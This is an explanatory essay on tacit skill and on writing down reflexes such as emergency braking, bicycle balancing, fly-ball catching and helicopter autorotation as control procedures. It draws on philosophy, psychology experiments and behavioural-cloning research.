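# Turning human emergency reflexes into explicit procedures for autonomous control systems

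## Tacit skill, reflexes and written procedures

A driver who brakes for a child stepping off the kerb usually cannot say afterwards what prompted the reaction. It may have been the child's speed, the turn of a head, a ball a moment earlier, or a combination the driver never noticed. Asked for the rule, most people would say that they saw the child and braked, which leaves out how near is too near, how hard to press the pedal and when to steer instead. People can drive for decades without settling these points, but the designers of an automated car have to settle them in advance, because a controller (the part of the system that turns sensor readings into steering, braking or flight commands) needs a definite method for doing so.

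A decision procedure gives an action for every input it covers. It may consist of rules, a table or a computation, and engineers may write it by hand or have a computer derive it, for instance from recordings of skilled people at work. Autopilots, collision-avoidance systems and self-driving cars all contain decision procedures for moments when a human would act by reflex, meaning here any fast response made without deliberation. Long before anyone had to program a skill into a car, philosophers and psychologists were asking what happens when someone tries to put one into words. Their answers are relevant to what an engineer can learn by asking a good driver.

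### Knowing more than one can tell

A tacit skill is an ability that a person exercises reliably but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" in *The Tacit Dimension*. Cycling was one of his standard examples. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) pointed out that a cyclist may have no idea how he stays upright, or a plainly wrong one, and still ride well.

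His explanation rests on two kinds of awareness. Someone watching a moving hand has focal awareness of the hand and subsidiary awareness of the clues that make it look like one steady object, including things at the edge of the visual field, the pull of the eye muscles, and the balance organ of the inner ear. The person relies on these clues without attending to them. Some are marginal, such as objects in the corner of the eye, and the person could look straight at them if he chose. Others, such as the contraction of an eye muscle, nobody can experience directly. A braking driver presumably uses both kinds of clue, but could report only the marginal ones when asked what he saw.

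Attending to the parts of a skilled action also disrupts the action. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring his playing to a halt, and *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) makes the same point about a batsman who looks at his bat and misses the ball. If this holds for driving, a driver who monitors his own emergency stop will change it, probably for the worse, so he has to describe it afterwards from memory.

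The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction two decades earlier in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945), where he attacked the view that an act is intelligent because the person considered a rule before acting. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a poor one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The poor player memorizes them all and still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one too. People can also consider a rule well or badly, so on this view considering a rule would itself require an earlier act of considering, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that certain things are true.

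Philosophers still argue over this. Some defenders of the older view hold that a skilled person can grasp the relevant truths without inwardly reciting them, so no regress starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* answers that appealing to such inner states begs the question against Ryle.

This dispute matters less for machines than one might expect. Ryle's regress arises when a person has to consider a rule before applying it. A computer executes an instruction without considering it first, so the argument doesn't rule out a written procedure that makes a vehicle brake for children. The chess player's difficulty remains in a different form, because somebody has to specify which patterns of sensor readings count as the situation the rule is for. Ryle accepted that one can always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He denied only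 that the person must have the explanation in mind while acting.

### Reflex, rule and reasoning

Startling at a loud bang is inborn, but braking for a child is a trained response, and the driver who now does it without thinking once did it slowly, under instruction. Polanyi described this change through a learner who memorises a driving manual without ever having seen a car, then matches the illustrations to the objects, tries out the operations at the wheel, and ends up driving with the text at the back of his mind. Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead making a similar point, that such a reflex arises when a creature that once acted on symbols forms the habit of acting directly on perception and drops the symbols. Engineers have more to work from with a trained reflex than with a startle because the instruction that formed it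 survives in manuals, although practised drivers no longer use them.

Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, wanted to predict how operators of large industrial plants would behave in rare accidents. He divided human performance into three levels. Skill-based behaviour, such as cycling or playing music, runs smoothly without conscious control once a person has formed an intention. Rasmussen argued that the senses are too slow to correct a rapid sequence of movements while it is under way, so the body launches the sequence from an internal model of how the surroundings behave and uses the senses mainly to keep that model up to date. People cannot describe how they control such movements or what information they use. Rule-based behaviour combines these routines according to a stored rule, which people can report and which may come from experience, a colleague or something like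 a recipe. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when a person has no rule for the situation and must set a goal, think up plans and test them, either mentally or by trial and error.

The boundary between skill and rule shifts with training and attention, so a learner may be able to describe an action that an expert cannot. The same scene can also involve all three levels. For a driver in a queue, the growing image of the car in front is what Rasmussen called a signal, because it continuously guides the driver's foot. That car's brake lights are a sign, because they trigger a learned routine. Brake lights on an otherwise empty motorway may become a symbol if the driver starts to reason from them about what lies ahead.

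People have trouble when they need to change levels. Rasmussen illustrated this with testimony to Congress by operators from Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. One operator explained that he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, and that the procedure was based on the accidents its designers had anticipated. Another recalled the crew searching for a procedure that nobody had written. Any written emergency procedure has this limit, including one for a machine. The operators could still reason about how the plant worked, but a controller that has only the procedure has nothing else to use.

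Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, tried to count what each of Rasmussen's levels contains for a newly licensed European driver. They took 128 skills from a driving-test list, 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on road traffic, and 65 knowledge-based behaviours, such as handling a skid, from documents on advanced driver training. By their count, an automatic emergency brake takes over one skill. These totals reflect how the documents are written more than how people drive. Checking the oil is among the 128 skills, although anyone who does it can explain how, and everything involved in stopping for a child takes up one line. The rules include the duty not to endanger others, which every driver can recite but which does not specify when to brake.

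### Limits of the body and limits of social understanding

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge stays unsaid only because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is hard to describe because of how bodies work, but research could in principle make it explicit. Collective tacit knowledge depends on an understanding of other people that comes from living in a society. Collins sees no way to make it explicit by incremental steps from present science, though he does not claim that nobody ever will.

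Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* classes balancing on a bicycle as somatic knowledge, which is held in the body, and riding in traffic as collective knowledge, which comes from society, because traffic depends on conventions and on what road users expect of one another. Most real performances mix the types. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Emergency braking divides in a similar way. The timing and pressure of the foot are somatic, while seeing that a child holding an adult's hand will probably wait, and that one chasing a dog will not, takes some understanding of how children, adults and dogs behave.

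In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Stephen Turner rejects Collins's category of collective tacit knowledge. He argues that Collins mistakes a logical point about what understanding presupposes for a factual claim about groups. Turner thinks people's social capacities for understanding and interpretation can explain the same things without any collective knowledge. If he is right, the skill of cycling in traffic may be less out of reach than Collins supposed, though a formula for balance would still not capture it.

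### What people can report about their own performance

Polanyi found experimental support in the work of the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when questioned. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding in 1956 and, by Polanyi's account, accepted it in 1960. In an experiment by Hefferline and his collaborators, subjects learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel. The experimenters had to amplify the muscle's electrical activity a million times to observe it. People can therefore learn a response without being able to identify its trigger or, in an extreme case, the response itself.

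*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments with tasks closer to steering a vehicle than those involving syllables and twitches. People controlled simulated systems on a computer and then answered written questions about them. Practice made them significantly better at control but had no effect on their answers.

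One of their systems was an imaginary sugar factory, in which the player chose the size of the workforce each turn and tried to hold sugar output at a target. The factory ran on one line of arithmetic, which the players did not see:

P(t) = 2 × W(t) − P(t−1)

W is the workforce in hundreds and P is the output in thousands of tons, and both range from 1 to 12. The program also shifted the output one step up or down at random on about two thirds of turns.

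Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, repeated the task with 38 students at the University of Bonn. Each student had two blocks of 30 turns to hold output at 9,000 tons, with anything from 8,000 to 10,000 counted as a hit. The students averaged 7.6 hits in the first block and 9.1 in the second, a gain too small to be statistically reliable. On 12 questions about what the factory would do next, they averaged 5 correct answers, compared with about 3 for random guessing. Someone who knew the equation could do far better at control by adding the target to the last output, halving the sum and hiring one worker for every 10 tons of the result, rounding where necessary. After an output of 5,000 tons, that means 700 workers. If the random shifts go up and down equally often, this method hits the target on about 25 turns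 in 30.

Berry and Broadbent had also found that better controllers tended to give worse answers, and some researchers took this as a sign of two antagonistic kinds of learning, only one of which people can report. Buchner and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. The factory has 144 combinations of current output and new workforce. A good controller settles near the target and keeps meeting the same few combinations, while a poor one wanders and sees more of them. Because the questions sampled the whole range, they favoured poor controllers. Two experiments gave this explanation limited support, as better controllers saw fewer combinations and people who saw more combinations gave better answers. The negative correlation is therefore poor evidence for a separate, unreportable kind of learning. Good drivers may likewise do badly on general questions about emergencies because they may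 have been in very few.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the broadest case against self-report in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They reviewed experiments in which researchers changed people's behaviour and also asked them about their feelings or motives. In one, by Valins and Ray, people afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The beat sped up at a slide announcing an electric shock but stayed steady at pictures of snakes. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but thought them irrelevant. When asked how frightened of snakes they were, however, they gave no sign of having become less afraid. Nisbett and Wilson's tally has seventeen entries in which verbal reports did not differ significantly between the groups, six in which the effect on behaviour was stronger than the effect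 on reports, and four exceptions.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who explain their own behaviour often do so without consulting any memory of the process. They choose a plausible cause, and they are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the supporting experiments used unsuitable statistical tests. The criticism has some force for judgements and attitudes. It matters less for braking, which depends heavily on perceiving distance and speed, because people's lack of awareness of their own processes is least disputed for perception. Nisbett and Wilson thought it absurd to ask someone how far he had relied on converging lines to judge depth. The difficulty for an engineer is that people answer such questions fluently anyway. A driver who says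 "I saw the child" is giving a plausible and probably true cause, but would give the same answer if something else had triggered the braking.

Interviews with experts can still be very useful if the interviewer does more than ask for the rule. In the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed, the interviewer takes an expert back through one difficult incident several times and asks what the person noticed, expected and considered at each turning point. Starting from a real incident avoids questions about situations the expert has never met. This method ought to recover much of what Rasmussen called rule-based behaviour. It ought also to recover most of what Collins called relational knowledge, in cases where the expert simply had not realised that anyone needed to be told. It may recover some marginal clues too. Polanyi noted that people in shock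 experiments could readily observe the clues once someone had identified them, and that some then avoided the shocks deliberately. Interviews probably cannot recover the pressure and timing of the foot. Experts also forget and invent a good deal when they describe past events, so the interviewer's notes need checking against what the expert does.

### Three meanings of "it can be written down"

The claim that a skill "can be written down" may mean that the performer can state the rule, that an observer can write a rule that predicts the behaviour, or that an engineer can write a different procedure that does the job. People easily confuse these meanings, and the evidence for each is different.

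Polanyi's argument and the experiments on verbal report give reason to doubt that performers can fully describe their own actions, at least fast and practised ones, but they leave open whether an observer could. Polanyi agreed that a motion study, in which someone else records and breaks down a movement, can identify acts that the performer could not name. He thought such studies were always incomplete, because a pupil who has learned the separate acts still has to find the knack of combining them. In the sugar factory experiment, an observer might try to predict a student's next choice from the combinations the student has already met. The prediction could succeed even if the student did not recognise the description, though this would not prove that the student's brain works that way.

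The engineer's procedure need not resemble the human skill. In the sugar factory task, halving the sum of the target and the last output differs completely from what the Bonn students appear to have done, and it would hit the target nearly three times as often. Neither Ryle nor Polanyi gives a reason why a procedure unlike the human skill could not also outperform people at braking. But in the sugar factory task, the experimenters had already fixed the target and decided what counted as a hit. On a street, somebody has to decide how many needless stops to accept so that the vehicle fails to brake for fewer children, and Collins would class that decision with the baker's judgement of an acceptable loaf.

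The cases from cycling, flying and driving test all three claims. Balancing a bicycle and catching a ball come first because observers have written down rules for these skills that the performers do not know.

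## Balancing a bicycle and catching a ball: rules the performer does not know

A moving bicycle stays up because it steers in the direction it is falling. If it tips to the left, a left turn brings the wheels back under the rider, much as someone balancing a broomstick on their palm moves their hand under the falling stick.

### The cyclist's formula

Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, quotes a rule that Polanyi gave for how sharply a cyclist must turn. For a given lean, the radius of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of lean. The rule follows from balancing two torques. Suppose the bicycle and rider have a combined mass m, centred a distance h from the ground, and lean at an angle θ. Gravity tips them further over with a torque of m × g × h × sin θ. On a curve of radius R at speed v, they also feel an outward force of mv²/R, which pushes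 them upright with a torque of (mv²/R) × h × cos θ. When the two torques are equal,

1/R = g × tan θ / v² ≈ gθ / v²

with θ in radians. Mass and height cancel out, so the same curve suits a child and an adult.

At 5 m/s, an ordinary cycling speed, a lean of 3 degrees (about 0.052 radians) requires a turn with a radius of 25 / (9.81 × 0.052), or about 49 m. At 2.5 m/s the radius is about 12 m, because halving the speed divides it by four. On a bicycle with a metre between its wheels, the front wheel has to turn by roughly 1.2 degrees at the higher speed and 4.7 degrees at the lower, which is why slow cyclists visibly wobble.

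The formula describes a balance of forces, and a rider who followed it exactly would keep leaning at 3 degrees and ride in a circle. To come upright, he has to turn more sharply than the formula specifies, then straighten the handlebars as the lean shrinks. The balance is also unstable. With the centre of mass a metre up and the handlebars held still, once an error in the lean is growing, it more than doubles every quarter of a second. The formula does not specify when to start steering, how quickly to turn or how far to overshoot.

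A beginner who had memorised the rule would need to judge his lean to within a degree, do the division and move the handlebars by a degree or two, several times a second. Polanyi thought the rule would not help a cyclist and, by Gourlay's account, Collins says the same of any rule someone might formulate for cycling. Collins attributes this to the limits of human bodies, so it does not stop an engineer from programming the rule into a computer with a fast sensor.

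Gourlay thinks Polanyi got the rule completely wrong, because a cyclist entering a turn first steers briefly the other way, as wet tyre tracks show. But this concerns how to start a turn. A cyclist who wants to go right steers left for a moment to make the bicycle fall to the right, then steers right, into the fall. This is compatible with steering into a fall to stay upright, and the engineer Rankine described both in 1869. Gourlay has a stronger case when he doubts that riders follow Polanyi's rule at all.

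### What the rider does and what the bicycle does

A rider's actions are hard to identify because a bicycle partly steers itself. When it leans, its front wheel turns the same way. *Bicycle stability in no hands riding*, in Physics Today, suggests checking this by pushing a bicycle along by the saddle. A recording of the handlebars therefore combines the rider's movements with the bicycle's own.

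To isolate the rider's steering, Doyle (1987), in *The Skill of Bicycle Riding*, built a bicycle without the usual self-steering and blindfolded its riders, who included his son, daughter and granddaughter. Instruments recorded the lean, the heading and the angle of the handlebars. The riders' steering had two components. One continuously followed, after a delay, the rate at which the bicycle was tipping. The other was a series of short, separate pushes that adjusted the angle of lean. The riders were thus responding mainly to how fast they were falling, whereas Polanyi's formula uses how far they have leaned. When Doyle applied this two-part law to a simulated bicycle, it moved almost exactly as the real riders had. His evidence comes from a few people riding slowly in a straight line, and he had only one usable recording of a rider manoeuvring. Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues (2011),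 in *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects*, still considered how people balance a bicycle an open question.

An engineer can build a bicycle that balances without settling that question. Bicycle robots that balance by steering turn into the fall, and so do steer-assist bicycles, in which a motor helps the rider at low speed. Sensors measure the lean and how fast it is changing, and a computer corrects the steering many times a second. In its simplest form the law is

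steering angle = a × lean + b × rate of lean

The number a has to be larger than g × L / v², where L is the wheelbase, because a smaller value would turn the bicycle less sharply than Polanyi's formula requires. For a one-metre wheelbase, a must exceed 0.4 degrees of steering per degree of lean at 5 m/s and 1.6 at 2.5 m/s, so the controller also has to measure the bicycle's speed. The second term damps the correction so that the bicycle does not swing over to the other side.

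Some bicycles balance with neither a rider nor a computer. People have long credited two features of the front wheel. The spinning wheel acts as a gyroscope and turns to the side when the bicycle tips, and it touches the road slightly behind the steering axis, so it trails like a castor on a shopping trolley. *The stability of the bicycle*, published in Physics Today, describes how David Jones tested both explanations by trying to build an unrideable bicycle. He could still just about ride without hands when a counter-rotating disc cancelled the gyroscopic effect, but not when he moved the wheel's point of contact ahead of the steering axis.

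Kooijman and colleagues removed both effects at once. Their bicycle has discs that spin backwards to cancel the rotation of its small wheels, and its front wheel touches the ground 4 mm ahead of the steering axis. They calculated that it would stabilise itself above 2.3 m/s. When they pushed it off without a rider, it stayed upright until it slowed to about 2 m/s, and when they knocked it sideways at a higher speed, it recovered. The bicycle steers into a fall because the weight on its steering assembly is lower than the weight on its frame. The lower weight falls faster, as a short pencil standing on end topples faster than a broomstick, and it turns the steering as it falls.

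Much of what looks like the rider's skill at normal speeds may therefore come from the bicycle. At very low speed the self-steering has little effect, and Doyle found almost no difference between his stripped bicycle and an ordinary one. In their 2011 experiment, Kooijman and colleagues also found that steering into a fall does not guarantee stability. They could give no simple physical explanation of why their own machine turns by the right amount at the right time, and had to solve the equations of motion for each design.

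### The gaze rule for catching

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder can run to catch a high ball without knowing where it will come down. He only has to watch the angle α between the horizontal and his line of sight to the ball.

Suppose the ball leaves at eye height, approaches at a horizontal speed u and returns to eye height after a time T. Without air resistance, its height at time t is ½gt(T − t). If the fielder is standing where it will come down, its horizontal distance from him is u(T − t). The tangent of the gaze angle is the height divided by the distance, and (T − t) cancels:

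tan α = gt / 2u

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate, g/2u. If the fielder instead runs towards the ball at a steady speed w that gets him there just in time, the distance is (u + w)(T − t) and the tangent still rises at a constant rate, g/2(u + w).

A ball stays up for 3 seconds and approaches a fielder at 15 m/s. If he is in the right place, his gaze angle is 18 degrees after one second, 33 after two and 44 at the end, so it rises more and more slowly. If he stands 5 m too far back, the tangent of the angle rises too slowly from the start and begins to fall after about 2.3 seconds. If he stands too far forward, the tangent rises faster and faster as the ball goes over his head. Chapman's result, as McLeod and Dienes state it, is that for a stationary fielder the tangent has zero acceleration if, and only if, he is standing where the ball will land.

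The resulting procedure, which researchers call optical acceleration cancellation, has a single quantity to correct. When the tangent's rise slows down, the fielder runs faster towards the ball or backs away more slowly. When the rise speeds up, he does the opposite. He arrives at the same moment as the ball without calculating where it will land.

### Testing the rule against its rivals

Chapman's proof assumes that the ball follows a perfect parabola, but air resistance changes the path of a real ball. Later analysis showed that even when air slows the ball, the gaze angle rises at a decreasing rate if the ball is going to hit the observer in the eye. Researchers filmed people catching balls thrown straight towards them and found that they ran at speeds that produced this pattern. *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010) reports that the theory accounted for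 99% of the variation in those data. *Catching fly balls* (Kistemaker, Faber and Beek, 2009) objects that the studies supporting the strategy ignored the catcher's own acceleration and the delay between seeing and moving.

Chapman's rule had two main rivals. In one, the fielder runs so that the ball's image appears to travel in a straight line, which matters only when he also has to move sideways. In the other, he predicts the landing point from an internal model of how balls fly. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes the case for prediction. Its supporters cited players such as Willie Mays, who seemed to glance at the ball, sprint to the spot and wait. Reed and colleagues answer that in some of these cases, a fielder who is already at the right depth but off to one side can run across and wait without breaking Chapman's rule.

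The theories are hard to tell apart using ordinary throws because they predict such similar running paths. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren therefore used virtual reality, where they could make a ball depart from its natural path. They compared three theories (Brown University, 2010) by testing eight baseball and four softball players from Brown's varsity teams (*How to Catch a Fly Ball*, Brown Alumni Magazine, 2010). The results favoured Chapman's rule, combined with a second rule for sideways movement. Warren took them as evidence against the idea that people carry a model of physical laws in their heads.

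A more recent experiment reached a different conclusion by changing gravity. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, analysed 11 people who wore headsets and ran after virtual footballs in nearly 10,000 trials, with gravity at its normal strength, 10% weaker or 10% stronger. The researchers compared the gaze rule with a model in which the runner keeps predicting the landing. A person who knows the real width s of the ball can work out its distance from its apparent width θ, and can then get its vertical speed from the rate ω at which the gaze angle is rising. At launch, the time left in the air is

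T = 2sω / (gθ)

The calculation uses a value for gravity, so someone who assumes the wrong value will run to the wrong place. Chapman's rule needs no such value. The runners' paths changed with gravity in a way that matched the predictive model, and the gaze rule could not reproduce the change even with extra adjustable terms. The best fit assumed that people relied about one fifth on Earth's gravity and four fifths on the gravity simulated in the headset.

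This is good evidence that people use some knowledge of gravity, at least in that task. But the ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight and participants pressed a button when they thought it had come down, which may have encouraged them to predict more than a fielder would. Under normal gravity the two models are almost indistinguishable, as Aguado and López-Moliner acknowledge, so an engineer building a catching machine could use either one on Earth. If conditions changed, a predictive machine with the wrong value for gravity would make errors that a machine using Chapman's rule would avoid.

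### What catchers say they do

In their first experiment, Reed and colleagues asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they would know whether to move forwards or backwards to catch a ball. Only one, a physics student trying to work out the answer on the spot, mentioned the gaze angle, and that student got the rest of the answer wrong. Some of the others credited experience. The rest said they watched for the highest point of the flight and ran forward if it was nearer to the thrower than to themselves. They can't be doing this, because fielders set off in the right direction before the ball reaches its highest point, and nothing they can see from where they stand marks that point.

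In the second experiment, 24 students heard an explanation of gaze angle and predicted how it would change for five different throws. They were correct up to 98% of the time about balls that would fall short or go overhead. For a ball caught at eye level, the case that matters most for catching, accuracy dropped to 28%. Most said their gaze would go up and then down, and they were as confident in this answer as in their correct ones.

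In the third experiment, nine students caught real balls while concentrating on their gaze, then immediately chose one of seven descriptions of how it had moved. Film of each student's catch closest to eye level showed that the angle of gaze had risen throughout, at a decreasing rate. One student chose that description. Six chose "up and then remaining constant", which is nearly right because the rise is slow by the end. The other two said their gaze had dropped sharply at the last moment. Nine people are enough to show only that such mistakes happen, but the conditions favoured accurate self-report, since the students knew what to look for and had just seen it.

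A machine built to move its gaze up and then down, as catchers say they do, would never catch a ball. Reed and colleagues describe a more successful approach that did not use the catchers' explanation. McLeod and Maass built a small neural network that took the changing gaze angle as input and produced forward or backward acceleration as output. The program kept the variants that got closest to the ball and recombined them. After about 50 rounds, the network ran so that its gaze angle rose at a decreasing rate, as people do, although nobody had given it that rule.

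### Constant bearing

If g is zero, Chapman's formula gives a tangent that does not rise. This is the constant-bearing rule, which applies to any two objects moving in straight lines at steady speeds. If they will collide at time T, the gap between them shrinks in proportion to (T − t) without changing direction, so each stays on the same bearing from the other.

Two cars approach a crossroads at right angles, one 60 m away at 20 m/s and the other 45 m away at 15 m/s, so both will arrive in 3 seconds. The driver of the first car sees the second 37 degrees to the side, and a second later, with 40 m and 30 m to go, it is still at 37 degrees. If the second car had started 60 m away, it would have moved from 45 to 48 degrees in that second and would pass behind the first. A car on a constant bearing can also stay hidden behind the same windscreen pillar all the way to the junction.

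People and animals can intercept a moving target by adjusting their course until its bearing stops changing. In catching, this rule is one candidate for the sideways part of the task, alongside Chapman's rule for depth. Sailors use it in reverse, to avoid collisions. Under the international collision regulations, they must assume a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change, and be aware that a risk may exist even when it does change, particularly with a very large ship or at close range. Because a ship has length, its bow can hit something while the bearing of its bridge is still changing. Bearing alone also does not show how soon the collision will happen.

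### How far the inference goes

Balancing a bicycle and catching a ball are unusually easy to describe, so they don't show that every fast skill contains a short formula an observer could find. The cyclist has to control one angle and the catcher has to control two, one for depth and one for sideways movement. Errors show up at once, and the person can correct them continuously. Nobody disputes what counts as success, and researchers can repeat the task thousands of times without hurting anyone.

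Chapman's rule does not cover when a fielder should give up on a ball. Whether he can reach it depends on how fast he can run. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, asked whether the rule could be extended to this judgement and concluded that people do not base it on optical acceleration. An alternative to finding separate rules is to treat catching as a problem of optimal control. The review *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a model of this kind, in which a computer looks for the movements with the best expected result when both perception and movement are uncertain. This approach can handle more complicated tasks, provided someone has defined a good result.

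A computer can track the bearing and distance of a child stepping off the kerb, but unlike a ball, the child may stop, turn back or start running. The driver may also have to choose between actions that cannot be blended. If a car could avoid the child by swerving either left or right, the average of the two would take it straight ahead, towards the child. A controller that reduces a single error towards zero cannot represent that choice. A driver makes it perhaps once in a lifetime, so observers have very little to study.

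## Copying pilots from recordings: flight simulators and model helicopters

An engineer can also try to copy a skill without finding the rule behind it. In behavioural cloning, a computer records what a skilled person sees and does from moment to moment, and a program then searches the recordings for a policy (a mapping from situations to actions) that would have led to the same choices. This avoids relying on people's answers about their own performance, which are unreliable.

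### Learning to fly from logs

Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, tried this with a flight simulator. They modified the program so that whenever the pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or flaps, it logged the control settings and the aircraft's state, including its airspeed, altitude, heading, pitch and roll. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, taking off, climbing to 2,000 feet, making two turns and returning to land. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, report that the logs contained about 90,000 entries in total.

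A pilot's action is usually a response to something he noticed earlier, and the researchers could not know what that was. They estimated that pilots take at least a second to respond to a sudden event, so they matched each action with the state of the aircraft some time before it, using an interval they had to choose themselves.

They also used their own knowledge of flying to make the task easier. They divided the flight into seven stages because climbing and landing call for different actions. They kept each pilot's data separate because one pilot may hold altitude with the throttle while another raises and lowers the nose, and a mixture of the two styles might not work at all.

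For each stage, a program called C4.5 built four decision trees, one each for the elevator (which tips the nose up or down), the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps, making 28 trees per pilot. A decision tree is a series of tests on the aircraft's state that ends in an action, and C4.5 picks the tests that best separate log entries with different actions. One pilot's elevator tree for take-off has only two tests. If the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, the autopilot keeps the elevator level. If the nose is lower and the aircraft is moving, the autopilot pulls the stick back sharply. The nose ends up at about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's usual figure, because the autopilot reproduces the pilot's delay as well as his actions.

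The researchers turned the trees into computer code that flew the simulator, although hand-written code still decided when each stage ended. The trees worked together without any explicit link. For example, one tree banked the aircraft and another pulled the stick back once the bank passed a threshold, which produced a coordinated turn.

The copies flew very smoothly, without many of the needless movements in the logs. Bain and Sammut call this a "clean-up effect". When a pilot's attention wanders, he drifts off course and then corrects, differently on every flight. C4.5 prunes branches that rest on only a few entries, so it discards most of these lapses and keeps the pilot's regular responses. The autopilot also averaged successive control settings, which must have made the flight smoother. But pruning can't distinguish a lapse from a rare but necessary response, so if a pilot had saved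 the aircraft from a stall once in 30 flights, C4.5 might have discarded that too.

The take-off tree is easy to read, but the trees for turning were so complicated that Bain and Sammut pruned them more than they otherwise would have to make them understandable in print. They concluded that cloned rules are often too large to follow easily. They also found that a clone could fail completely in a situation outside its training data, because it linked situations to actions without representing the pilot's goals.

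Later work therefore put goals back in. Stirling's method starts by asking an expert to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each quantity that matters. An expert may well be able to do this even if he can't explain how he flies. The computer then works out which control to use for each deviation, including cases where another control has failed, and compresses the results into decision trees. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut's system learned both the goals and the control skill from recordings, and could reuse the manoeuvres on a route that also included new ones.

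### Landing a helicopter without its engine

When a helicopter's engine fails, a skilled pilot can still land by autorotation. The pilot descends so that air flowing up through the rotor keeps it spinning, then uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow down just above the ground. *Autonomous Autorotation of an RC Helicopter* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2008) describes the first controller to do this, built for a radio-controlled model.

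Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) report in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* that their group first wrote flight paths by hand, which produced flips and rolls at the level of a novice. The group failed repeatedly with the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground, because a path the helicopter could physically follow was too hard to work out by hand. When they derived the path from an expert's demonstrations instead, the helicopter flew it on the first attempt.

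For autorotation, they recorded the same pilot and divided his descents into three phases:

| Phase | What the controller aimed for | Where the target came from |
|---|---|---|
| Glide, down to 9 m | Rotor at 1,150 revolutions per minute, 8 m/s forwards, 5 m/s downwards, level | Typical values from the pilot's glides |
| Flare, from 9 m to 0.5 m | A path that slows the helicopter almost to a stop | The pilot's best flare, slowed down so that it ended with no forward speed |
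| Landing, from 0.5 m | Level, with zero velocity, while the rotor runs down and the helicopter sinks | Set by the researchers |

The flare leaves little time for correction. A helicopter 9 m above the ground and descending at 5 m/s would hit the ground in under two seconds if it did not slow down.

The researchers used flight recordings to model how the helicopter accelerates in response to its controls, rather than to copy the pilot's stick movements. They then wrote a cost function, a formula that penalised departures from the target speed, altitude, orientation and rotor speed, and the computer calculated the control movements with the lowest expected cost. If a gust pushes the helicopter somewhere the pilot never went, this controller can calculate a way back to the path, whereas a cloned decision tree like those in *Learning to Fly* can only apply its answer for the nearest recorded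 situation.

The helicopter made 25 autorotation landings without damage, an impressive record for a first attempt. However, a controller that failed one time in ten would still have a 7% chance of 25 successes in a row. The researchers also made the emergency easier than a real one. They started each test from a hover, flew forwards for two seconds, cut the engine and switched on the autorotation controller themselves. The controller did not have to detect the failure or choose somewhere to land.

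The Californian company Skyryse later automated autorotation in a full-size helicopter, landing a modified Robinson R66 this way in July 2023 and dozens more times in the following months, according to AIN's *Skyryse achieves first automated helicopter autorotation landing* (2023).

### How small errors grow

A policy cloned from stick movements can do worse in flight than its accuracy on the recordings suggests, because each of its actions affects what it encounters next. A small mistake can take it into a situation the expert never met, where it is more likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that if a copy makes a mistake with probability e per step in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as e × T² mistakes over T steps.

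The square comes from adding up the consequences of the first mistake. Suppose that after one mistake the copy is lost and gets every later step wrong. As long as e × T is small, the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is about e. A mistake at step 1 spoils all T steps, a mistake at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore about

e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] ≈ eT² / 2

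This is half the limit that Ross and colleagues give, but it grows at the same rate. Suppose a copy steers five times a second, or 300 steps a minute, and makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps. If it could recover from each mistake at once, it would average 0.3 wrong steps in a minute. If it can never recover, the formula gives 45, and an exact calculation gives 41. Over two minutes, the exact figure rises to 149, nearly four times as many.

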